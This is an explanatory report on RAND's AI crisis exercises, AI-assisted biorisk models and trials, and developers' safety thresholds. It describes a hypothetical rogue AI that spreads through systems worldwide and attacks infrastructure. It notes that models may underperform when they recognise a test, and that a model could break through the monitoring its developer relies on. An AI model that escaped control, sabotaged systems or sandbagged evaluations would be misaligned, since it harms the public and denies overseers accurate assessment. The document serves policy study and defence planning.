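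## RAND's simulated AI crises and the decisions they exposed

The raters in the capability-based planning pilot could work through a crisis on paper and assume that a competent government was in charge. A crisis exercise puts about a dozen people in the roles of officials and makes them choose before they know what is happening. A planner can write "shut down the infected systems" without giving details, but a player who gives that order has to say which systems, and the others ask who owns them and whether the government has the power to shut them down. If nobody knows, the group has found a question that a real government would need to settle before a crisis.

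### How a Day After exercise runs

RAND first used its "The Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it ran a version about information warfare, based on an imagined conflict with Iran, six times in five months, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The current series, Day After AGI, is named for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

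*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the format, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on the first events, they discuss options drafted by their fictional staff and agree on advice for the President. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their advice. Some groups also backcast from the crisis.

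RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. Their after-action report lists the judgments the advice depended on, the government capabilities the players wanted, and the plans ("playbooks") that somebody should have written in advance.

RAND sets its simulated crises 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like today's, whereas threatcasting looks ten years ahead. RAND chose the shorter period because AI improves so quickly. As a result, its players face the laws, agencies and weak points that exist now.

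### An attack by an unknown attacker

In Robot Insurgency, a simulation RAND ran four times in 2025, an unknown attacker has targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the story, the players hear that autonomous AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

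All four groups began by arguing about who was responsible, because the answer determined whether the United States should prepare to fight China or seek its close cooperation, and it could hardly do both at once. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

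Identifying the attacker changed most of the discussion.

| Subject | Attacker unknown | AI agents identified |
|---|---|---|
| China | Possible enemy | Necessary partner |
| Use of force | Deter or defeat the states under suspicion | Strike the AI, by anything from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| Infrastructure | Decide what to unplug before the attack reaches it | Assume much of it is compromised and restore it from backups |
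| The public | Prevent panic | Decide whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying robots |
| Main unknown | Who did this? | What does the AI want, and can anyone talk to it? |

A simple calculation shows why the players valued fast attribution so highly. The losses are invented.

| Response | China did it | AI agents did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 3 | 10 |
| Work with China | 8 | 3 |
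| Strengthen defences only | 5 | 5 |

If *p* is the probability that China did it, mobilising has an expected loss of 10 − 7*p*, and working with China has one of 3 + 5*p*. Working with China is best when *p* is below 0.4, mobilising is best when it is above about 0.71, and strengthening defences is best in between. At *p* = 0.5, the group's lowest expected loss is 5, from strengthening defences. Learning the truth immediately would reduce that loss by 2, to 3. But if each day of waiting adds 0.5 to the loss, a four-day wait cancels the reduction, and in the scenario the information takes a week to arrive.

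The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" measures, those worth taking regardless of who had attacked. They named strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres is not truly no-regret, because it would cut off innocent customers, as in the escaped-model example.

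In other cyber crisis games, doubt about whether a government was behind an attack also made players slower and more tentative, according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). But RAND's players said fear of further attacks would push them towards aggressive and disruptive action. Real officials would probably feel both pressures at once.

### From an impossible order to a safeguard

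In every run, the players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Shutting down everything would do great harm, so they asked for a way to switch off only the riskiest systems. That would require knowing which robots, drones and control systems the country uses, and being able to reach the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players said that an attacker who controls a machine's software could disable an off switch in that software, so the switch might have to be physical. Two backcasting groups worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

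One order therefore produced several safeguards with different lead times. An agency could probably compile a list of systems and contacts within months. Owners would mostly install physical switches as they replaced old machines, which could take many years. A government that wants the switches in place for a crisis in the early 2030s may have to decide soon.

The players had the same trouble deciding what to unplug first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but they wanted to know which infrastructure was most at risk and how to take it offline safely.

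They also asked for a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel for talking to China about rogue AI. The channel is much easier to set up early. The players wanted it most in the second turn, but it would also have helped in the first, when they were still wondering whether China was the attacker.

All four groups made plans that depended on reaching companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks the government needed for its response. If a quarter of all groups would notice a problem like this, four runs would have a 32% chance of missing it (0.75⁴), and ten runs about 6%. This is a strong argument for repeating a short exercise instead of holding one long one.

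The exercise did not show that the safeguards players wanted were feasible. Players could ask for rapid attribution without explaining how investigators would achieve it, and the script gave them the answer in the second turn. Some of their ideas for fighting back would also make poor plans. For instance, electromagnetic pulse weapons could disable hospital electronics along with the AI.

### A virus released by accident

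Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten runs with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus gets out by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended on four judgments:

- whether AI only strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally;
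- whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors;
- when to escalate, and what would deter the groups seeking such weapons;
- how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

The second judgment matters for safeguards because restrictions on models could stop people unknown to intelligence agencies, but only while somebody controls access to the models. Pursuing threat actors still works after the models have spread, but the government has to know who they are. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the full report, the players judged that advanced AI capabilities probably could not be contained and put resilience first, including medical countermeasures such as vaccines, while seeing a need for both kinds of restriction.

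Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, to detect an unusual disease soon after it starts to spread. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, and monitoring of who was acquiring the weapons. Surveillance is attractive because it works regardless of who made the virus or whether they meant to release it. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the players could not settle on their main response until they knew who the attacker was.

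Still, the ranking partly reflects the format. A Day After exercise begins after the harm has happened, so players ask for things that help after a release, when it is too late for deterrence. The result is good evidence that people managing a pandemic would miss early warning badly, but much weaker evidence that a government should spend its next billion dollars on surveillance instead of laboratory safety. A separate exercise on AI and biology, described in NTI's *safeguarding against global catastrophe*, drew more attention to prevention. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concluded that existing security regimes could not handle the problem but that someone could intervene at several points before an attack.

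### Other crises and other governments

RAND ran Two Moonshots, a scenario with no attack, six times. In it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players needed to know whether either technical claim was true. Players in two very different crises therefore asked for government experts who can assess an AI system quickly, which confirms the demand for them.

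Players approached China differently in the two scenarios. In Robot Insurgency, every group wanted China's cooperation once it knew that AI agents were to blame. In Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. A channel to China therefore looks useful in both crises, but Robot Insurgency probably overstates how readily officials would use it, because it gave the two countries a common enemy.

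RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

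The Europeans spent much of their time deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. For the Americans, 26 deaths and attacks around the world made the crisis obvious. Such thresholds may therefore be necessary for crises that build slowly but not for sudden ones. The European officials also wanted independent experts, because they had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

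In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the criminals, much as in the earlier blackout example. These sessions are a useful but limited check on the American viewpoint, since RAND helped design them too.

### Who was in the room

Fifty people took part in the four Robot Insurgency runs: seven current or former government principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group had no principals, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. RAND found the officials partly through their work on AI, their interest in it and recommendations from other invitees, so people who consider the subject overblown were probably less likely to come.

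The designers also influenced the findings. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control, and in every run the attacker turns out to be AI. A group that wanted to mobilise against China always learns it was mistaken. If the second turn sometimes revealed China as the attacker, other groups would learn that they had trusted it too much. RAND's notetakers also record needs that no player names but that they think the discussion implies, and another notetaker might infer different ones.

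RAND's games had no control group. A fair test would randomly assign groups either to learn the attacker's identity at the start or to have it withheld. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes games that researchers built as experiments of this general kind, such as Tantalus, which collects data from many players to study deterrence in cyberspace. RAND has suggested letting future players identify the attacker quickly, which would be a step towards such a test.

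Testing whether knowing the attacker was AI affects groups' willingness to work with China would take a feasible number of runs. If 30% of groups chose to work with China when they did not know the attacker and 80% did when they knew it was AI, the standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about a dozen groups of each kind. If the figures were 30% and 50%, the test would need about 90 of each. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, gave an early count of 52 runs across nine scenarios. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total has since reached the hundreds, so RAND could have run the smaller test with a fraction of them.

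### Games in which the other side moves

In Intelligence Rising, an older game, players face live opponents instead of a fixed script. Teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China and Microsoft, racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from 2020 to 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

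Some results support RAND's. Governments usually reacted slowly, and cooperation between rivals was hard to arrange and hard to trust. But live opponents also revealed things that a script can miss. Players constantly stole each other's AI models and secrets. Companies promised governments they would put safety first, then often neglected it. Teams that were losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A planner who had seen only Two Moonshots might worry about who reaches AGI first and overlook how the loser might respond.

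Another weakness is that the findings are impressions, not counts of what happened. They are based on the recollections of three lead facilitators, who also wrote the paper, collected by an independent interviewer. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about an AI race leading to war. Their experience may have taught them something true about races, but the worry may also come from spending four years watching a game whose rules set up a race.

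### What players say and what officials do

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, or the reverse. RAND largely avoids this problem by asking players to represent an office without imitating anyone who has held it. The drawback is that their advice reflects what experienced people think a government should do, which may be far from what a particular president would do.

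The 2018 pandemic exercise Clade X shows how large that gap can be. It also simulated National Security Council meetings, with ten prominent figures from security and public health playing US leaders, according to PreventionWeb. Global Health Now's *Clade X* (2018) reports that the players quickly made the case against travel bans. Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention playing that same role, called them "not effective, impractical and potentially harmful". Less than two years later, as COVID-19 spread, the President barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. Gerberding knew the job well, so inexperience does not explain the difference. The real decision was up to a president facing a frightened public and an election.

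Exercises are better at finding gaps than at getting people to close them. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived, many of the recommendations had not been fully carried out. A good exercise can also come too late. In February 2020, NTI gathered senior leaders in Munich to rehearse a biological emergency, using a scenario it had developed the year before. They found important gaps, but COVID-19 was already spreading.

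An after-action report is therefore more useful if it assigns each gap an owner and a deadline. The next exercise can then check whether the new list or switch exists and whether it helps players make better decisions. Smith and colleagues plan to do part of this by rerunning Robot Insurgency with improved defences and ready-made playbooks, much as the water planners amended a plan and tested it again.

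### Rehearsals inside the AI companies

In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected an event on this scale within six to 12 months. OpenAI told Axios that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

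The rehearsals covered the political reaction as well as the harm. The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They expected obstacles to this, including a Congress that understands little about AI, an economy that depends on building data centres, and open-weight models already in circulation. According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

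It makes sense to draft such laws early, because a legislature in a panic will probably use whatever text is ready. One candidate, a bill requiring a kill switch for advanced AI, has support from both parties and some companies, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. RAND's players had the same doubt about shutting down every robot and asked for a more selective method. Companies also have an interest in which text is ready, and if a government leaves the drafting to them, the only detailed proposals available after a catastrophe may come from the industry it wants to regulate.

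RAND has also begun to study the public reaction. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about AI causing severe economic disruption. Players had to plan for a possible collapse of social legitimacy, as well as economic stability and technical control. Public anger could directly affect a government's options, since officials may need the public to follow instructions from companies it no longer trusts.

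Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that the companies are repeating a script cybersecurity experts have used for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward. Lawson complains that journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites a rehearsal as proof that an attack is coming, but it applies less to RAND's more specific findings. If officials do not know which machines they could switch off, they need to find out even if the attack never comes. The companies hold their rehearsals in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have found similar gaps in their own systems.

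## Planning for AI-assisted biological attack when the attacker is unknown

Players in RAND's Viral Uplift exercise put disease surveillance first, but their crisis began after the virus was out. Planners who want to prevent an attack have to start earlier, without knowing whether the attacker will be one angry graduate, a terrorist organisation or a government, or how much AI would help each. The usual approach is a simple risk model that multiplies a few factors for each type of attacker. Nobody can estimate most of these factors with confidence, but the model shows which safeguards depend on which assumptions.

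### The risk model

A biological attack has to pass through several stages. Somebody must intend it, acquire the knowledge and materials, produce the weapon and release it. The response then determines how much harm follows. For one type of actor,

expected harm per year = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of actors of that type, *a* is the chance that one of them tries in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and *h* is the harm if it does. The planner calculates this for each type of actor and adds up the results.

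*Uplift* is the extra ability to do harm that an actor gains from AI. It mainly raises the chance of getting through the knowledge stage, which is part of *s*. That chance cannot exceed one, so the same AI model multiplies the risk most for people who start with the least knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how the effect varies between actors. A lone person gets information and help with troubleshooting but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can do more with the same advice because it can pool its skills and equipment. A state already employs experts and gains less in relative terms, but a modest improvement may matter more for a state than for other actors. In the model, that would mostly appear as a larger *h*.

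The numbers in this example are invented. Attempts per year are *N* × *a*, and arrows show the change when AI becomes available.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of having the knowledge | Chance of completing the other stages | Deaths if the attack succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person | 1 | 0.01 → 0.2 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 10 → 200 |
| Organised group | 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.25 | 40,000 | 200 → 400 |
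| State | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | 50,000 → 75,000 | 400 → 600 |

AI multiplies the risk from lone people by 20, doubles the risk from groups and raises the risk from states by half, yet it adds about 200 expected deaths for each type of attacker. A developer that tested only novices would find a large effect but miss two-thirds of the added harm. If lone people had no chance of doing the physical work, however, the 20-fold gain in knowledge would not help them, so it matters a great deal whether AI also helps in the laboratory.

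### What the trials found

AI helps novices a lot with written and computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written questions to ten people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer computer tasks with either AI or only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

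*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found much less benefit from AI. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. The organisers supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, and the AI models had no safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

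That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found no significant difference, but it had only ten participants.

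*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined notebooks and AI conversations from the larger trial and found that a lack of hands-on skill may explain less of the novices' failure than it first appeared to. One task began with planning on a computer. The original results suggested that 56 people with AI had planned correctly, and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. In fact, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, partly because the AI models had often given wrong advice. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41%, though those 29 may also have been more able than the rest. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

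Laboratory automation could also lower the physical barrier. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, automated laboratories are reducing the need for years of hands-on training, so planners should probably not treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit on lone attackers.

Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but trials are slow. One of the researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running a trial about every six months, and advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

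There is less evidence about skilled attackers, although they may matter more under the risk model. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, participants with AI wrote plans that scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. By mid-2026, nobody had published a hands-on laboratory trial with experts.

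The measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. The AI company Reflection compared its new model with the existing model Kimi K3 in a small written trial that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as not statistically significant. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds, but if every developer compares its model with the last one, each step can look small while the total uplift over using the internet alone keeps growing. The tests may also understate what a model can do, because a model that recognises a trial may perform worse in it (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

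### How far the forecasts differ

The trials measure how much AI helps with particular tasks, but someone still has to estimate how that help changes the chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

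The experts also considered a future in which AI lets half of non-experts make a live virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with two safeguards, which removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Companies would keep their leading models closed and hard to jailbreak, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. However, developers already release powerful open-weight models, so the first safeguard is only partly available.

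Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a six-factor version of the risk model to lone attackers and very small groups. If AI let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus and also helped with planning an attack, the number of people able to do the technical work would rise 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly able people would have less training and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

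Individual forecasters disagree even more than these medians suggest. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before the results of the large laboratory trial came out. A quarter of them put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%.

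When 65 of these forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

Forecasters thus expected AI to succeed on a written test later than it did, but expected success in the laboratory too early. The 2025 experts had also said that matching the virologists would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%, yet Parry and colleagues' median estimate was 0.3% after o3 had matched them. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Even so, a government that had made that test its trigger for action might have responded to a result that later forecasters mostly discounted.

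### What each safeguard assumes about the attacker

*Model restrictions* include refusals, filters and limits on who can use the most capable models. Their usefulness depends heavily on who the attacker is, because they work on people who lack the knowledge and have to get it from a company that enforces the restrictions. They can fail even against these people. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a review in which 61.5% of the AI biology tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A state can also avoid the restrictions by training its own model.

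Restrictions designed to stop novices may miss more skilled users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked worrying uses of Claude by scientists. Scientists ask better questions and usually have legitimate reasons, which makes harmful requests harder to spot.

In *DNA synthesis screening*, suppliers check who is ordering and what they are ordering. Its effectiveness depends less on who the attacker is, since it applies to anyone who has to buy DNA, whichever AI model advised them. But an insider at a respected laboratory may pass the customer check, and a state can use its own facilities. Screening also needs updating as AI design improves, because older systems mostly look for similarity to known hazards.

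A government can use disease surveillance, protective equipment and rapid vaccines without knowing who the attacker is. Surveillance helps only after people have begun to fall ill. Good masks work against many airborne diseases, but the government has to stockpile them beforehand. A vaccine has to be developed for the particular disease, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach the public, so a faster process would have to be ready in advance.

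This table continues the invented example, with AI available. In this example, restrictions remove 60% of the harm from lone people and 25% from groups, and screening removes 50% and 30%, respectively. Neither affects states. The three response measures together remove 40% of the harm from lone people and groups but 30% from states, which can study the defences and plan around them.

| Deaths prevented per year | Lone person | Organised group | State |
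|---|---|---|---|
| Model restrictions | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| DNA synthesis screening | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Surveillance, equipment and vaccines | 80 | 160 | 180 |

A planner who expects a lone attacker would rank restrictions first and response measures last, while one who expects a group would do the reverse. If the planner has no idea who will attack, response measures have the smallest worst-case regret, at 40 deaths a year, compared with 180 for each of the other options.

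### The case for defences that work against anyone

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI might go badly, argues for early detection, fast vaccines, protective equipment and synthesis screening. It treats model restrictions mainly as a way to "buy time", because freely available models keep improving. Detection, vaccines and protective equipment would also help in natural pandemics, so government spending on them would be useful even if no attack occurred.

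Delays in building the response measures can reverse the ranking. Suppose they take five years to build and restrictions on models work at once. Over ten years, the restrictions would prevent 1,000 deaths from attacks by organised groups, and the response measures would prevent 800. But if downloadable models make the restrictions useless after two years, the restrictions would prevent only 200. The sensible plan is to restrict models now and start building the response measures immediately, since the restrictions may stop working before those measures are ready.

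How much to spend is harder to judge. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 extra deaths a year from lone attackers with AI, which the report values at about $100 billion. A programme that prevented 40% of these deaths would be worth about $40 billion a year. But the 90% range for total deaths from such attacks is 1,200 to 305,000, so at the same value per life, preventing 40% of them could be worth from $4 billion to about $1 trillion. A finance ministry could use the same model to reject the programme or to approve almost any budget for it. The programme's benefit in natural pandemics may be a better argument for funding it, because that benefit can be estimated from the historical record.

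States remain the hardest attackers to defend against. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis with nine layers of defence. According to that analysis, governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state. Deterrence requires a credible chance of identifying the attacker afterwards, so governments also need investigators who can trace an outbreak to its source. Response measures may add a little deterrence, since an attack is less attractive if the target can contain it. But a state could use an agent that does not spread from person to person, and masks and vaccines might then come too late for most victims.

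### What the risk models cannot yet do

Planners have no past AI catastrophes to check a whole risk model against, but they can test parts of one, for example with randomised trials. Jackson and colleagues suggest this in their report on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts. The 2025 laboratory trial tested one such part, novices' practical skills, but it could not measure how many people would want to attack or how well a government would respond.

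Most of the models also assume that their factors are independent. Suppose an attack has three stages and one person in ten can manage each. If the stages are independent, one person in a thousand gets through all three. But if the same people can manage every stage, one in ten gets through, which is 100 times as many. AI probably makes this problem worse, because an AI model that improves at one stage usually improves at others. Doubling the chance of success at all three stages multiplies the risk by eight. These links are hard to model, since even Righetti's six factors have 15 pairs.

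The models also usually treat attackers and defenders as fixed. Like the blackout calculation, they cover only the attacks somebody listed, so the workshop participants thought many current estimates might be lower bounds. Righetti's figures, for instance, leave out state attackers. A lower bound can help a planner compare safeguards, but a company should not use one to declare its model safe.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and checking which results they share. Two models might give very different death tolls and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which could be enough for a decision. In the invented example, though, changing the attacker reverses the order. If all the models assume a lone novice, planners can't infer from a shared ranking how the safeguards would rank against a state.

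## Developers' danger thresholds and the laws built on them

An AI developer has to decide what protections a new model needs before releasing it, even when experts' estimates of the danger differ 200-fold. Many developers handle this with *if-then commitments*, promises to take a stated measure if a model crosses a stated threshold. They publish these promises in *frontier safety frameworks*, which explain how the company will look for and respond to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since built on these frameworks.

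### Promising in advance

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Anthropic had published its first framework a year earlier, and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, later joined the company. The essay's main example is an AI model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, its developer must prevent customers from easily getting such help and delay the model if necessary.

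Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it will, can still agree on what to do if it does. Promising a safeguard in advance places little burden on a developer if the danger never appears, and it gives the developer a reason to start work on the safeguard early. The Environment Agency's triggers on the Thames have the same advantages, but AI developers have found it much harder than the agency to tell when they have reached a trigger.

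### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A developer works backwards from a harm to a safeguard in six steps. It names the harm, describes who could cause it and how, identifies the AI capability that would make this feasible, designs an early test for that capability, chooses a safeguard, and adds a margin because tests can miss things and models improve between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about the third step. The company analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

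The table covers one threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework (threshold wording from September 2025).

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | An attack that could do catastrophic damage | More frequent terrorism with known weapons | Additional harm on a severe scale |
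| Threat actor | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| AI capability | Significant help in making and using a weapon | Meaningful help in making one, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough uplift to cause the additional harm |
| Early test | No test fixed in advance | The company's own evaluations | "Early warning evaluations" based on threat scenarios |
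| Safeguard | Filters, checks on users exempt from them, security against theft | Security during development, protection against misuse before release | Security for the model, protection against misuse before release |
| Margin | Safeguards if the company cannot rule the AI capability out | Safeguards even without definitive evidence | An alert that should sound before a model reaches the threshold |

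OpenAI's safeguards follow from its threat model. It requires security against theft while it is still developing a model, because a thief could strip out the filters. It requires protection against misuse only before release, since outsiders cannot use the model until then. For hacking, it adds safeguards against the model itself when its own staff use it on a large scale, because a model that is good at hacking could break through the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

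The margin has to cover progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and kept a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the dangerous level. A model that barely passed could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level of effective compute before its next test. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it thought the science of testing could not support a precise one. It also lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, since frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. At the 129-day doubling time in the earlier example, the length of the tasks a model can complete grows about 2.7-fold in six months.

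### An alarm that nobody could confirm

The first big trial of a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. The most important were classifiers, AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) judged that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost and that its threshold policy had pushed it to develop better filters.

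Eight days before the release, Anthropic had dropped theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that the model would have to meet. Anthropic's reason fits the threat model, in which the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unfiltered model. A trick for getting past the filters could spread to that many people more easily than a stolen copy could. But the timing makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the threat model or the release date prompted the change.

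Adopting a safeguard before confirming that a model has crossed a danger threshold makes sense when the safeguard costs little relative to the harm it would prevent. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm the safeguard would then prevent, and *C* its cost, the safeguard is worth having when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If filters cost 1 and would prevent a harm of 20, they are worth having at any probability above 5%. A long pause that prevents the same harm at a cost of 10 needs a probability above 50%. A company that puts the probability at 30% should therefore switch on the filters but not pause, and "we cannot rule it out" is a better reason for filters than for a pause.

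Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. That mostly failed because Anthropic was too uncertain about the risk to make a strong case. It calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests are so easy that passing them doesn't prove the risk is high. Laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question.

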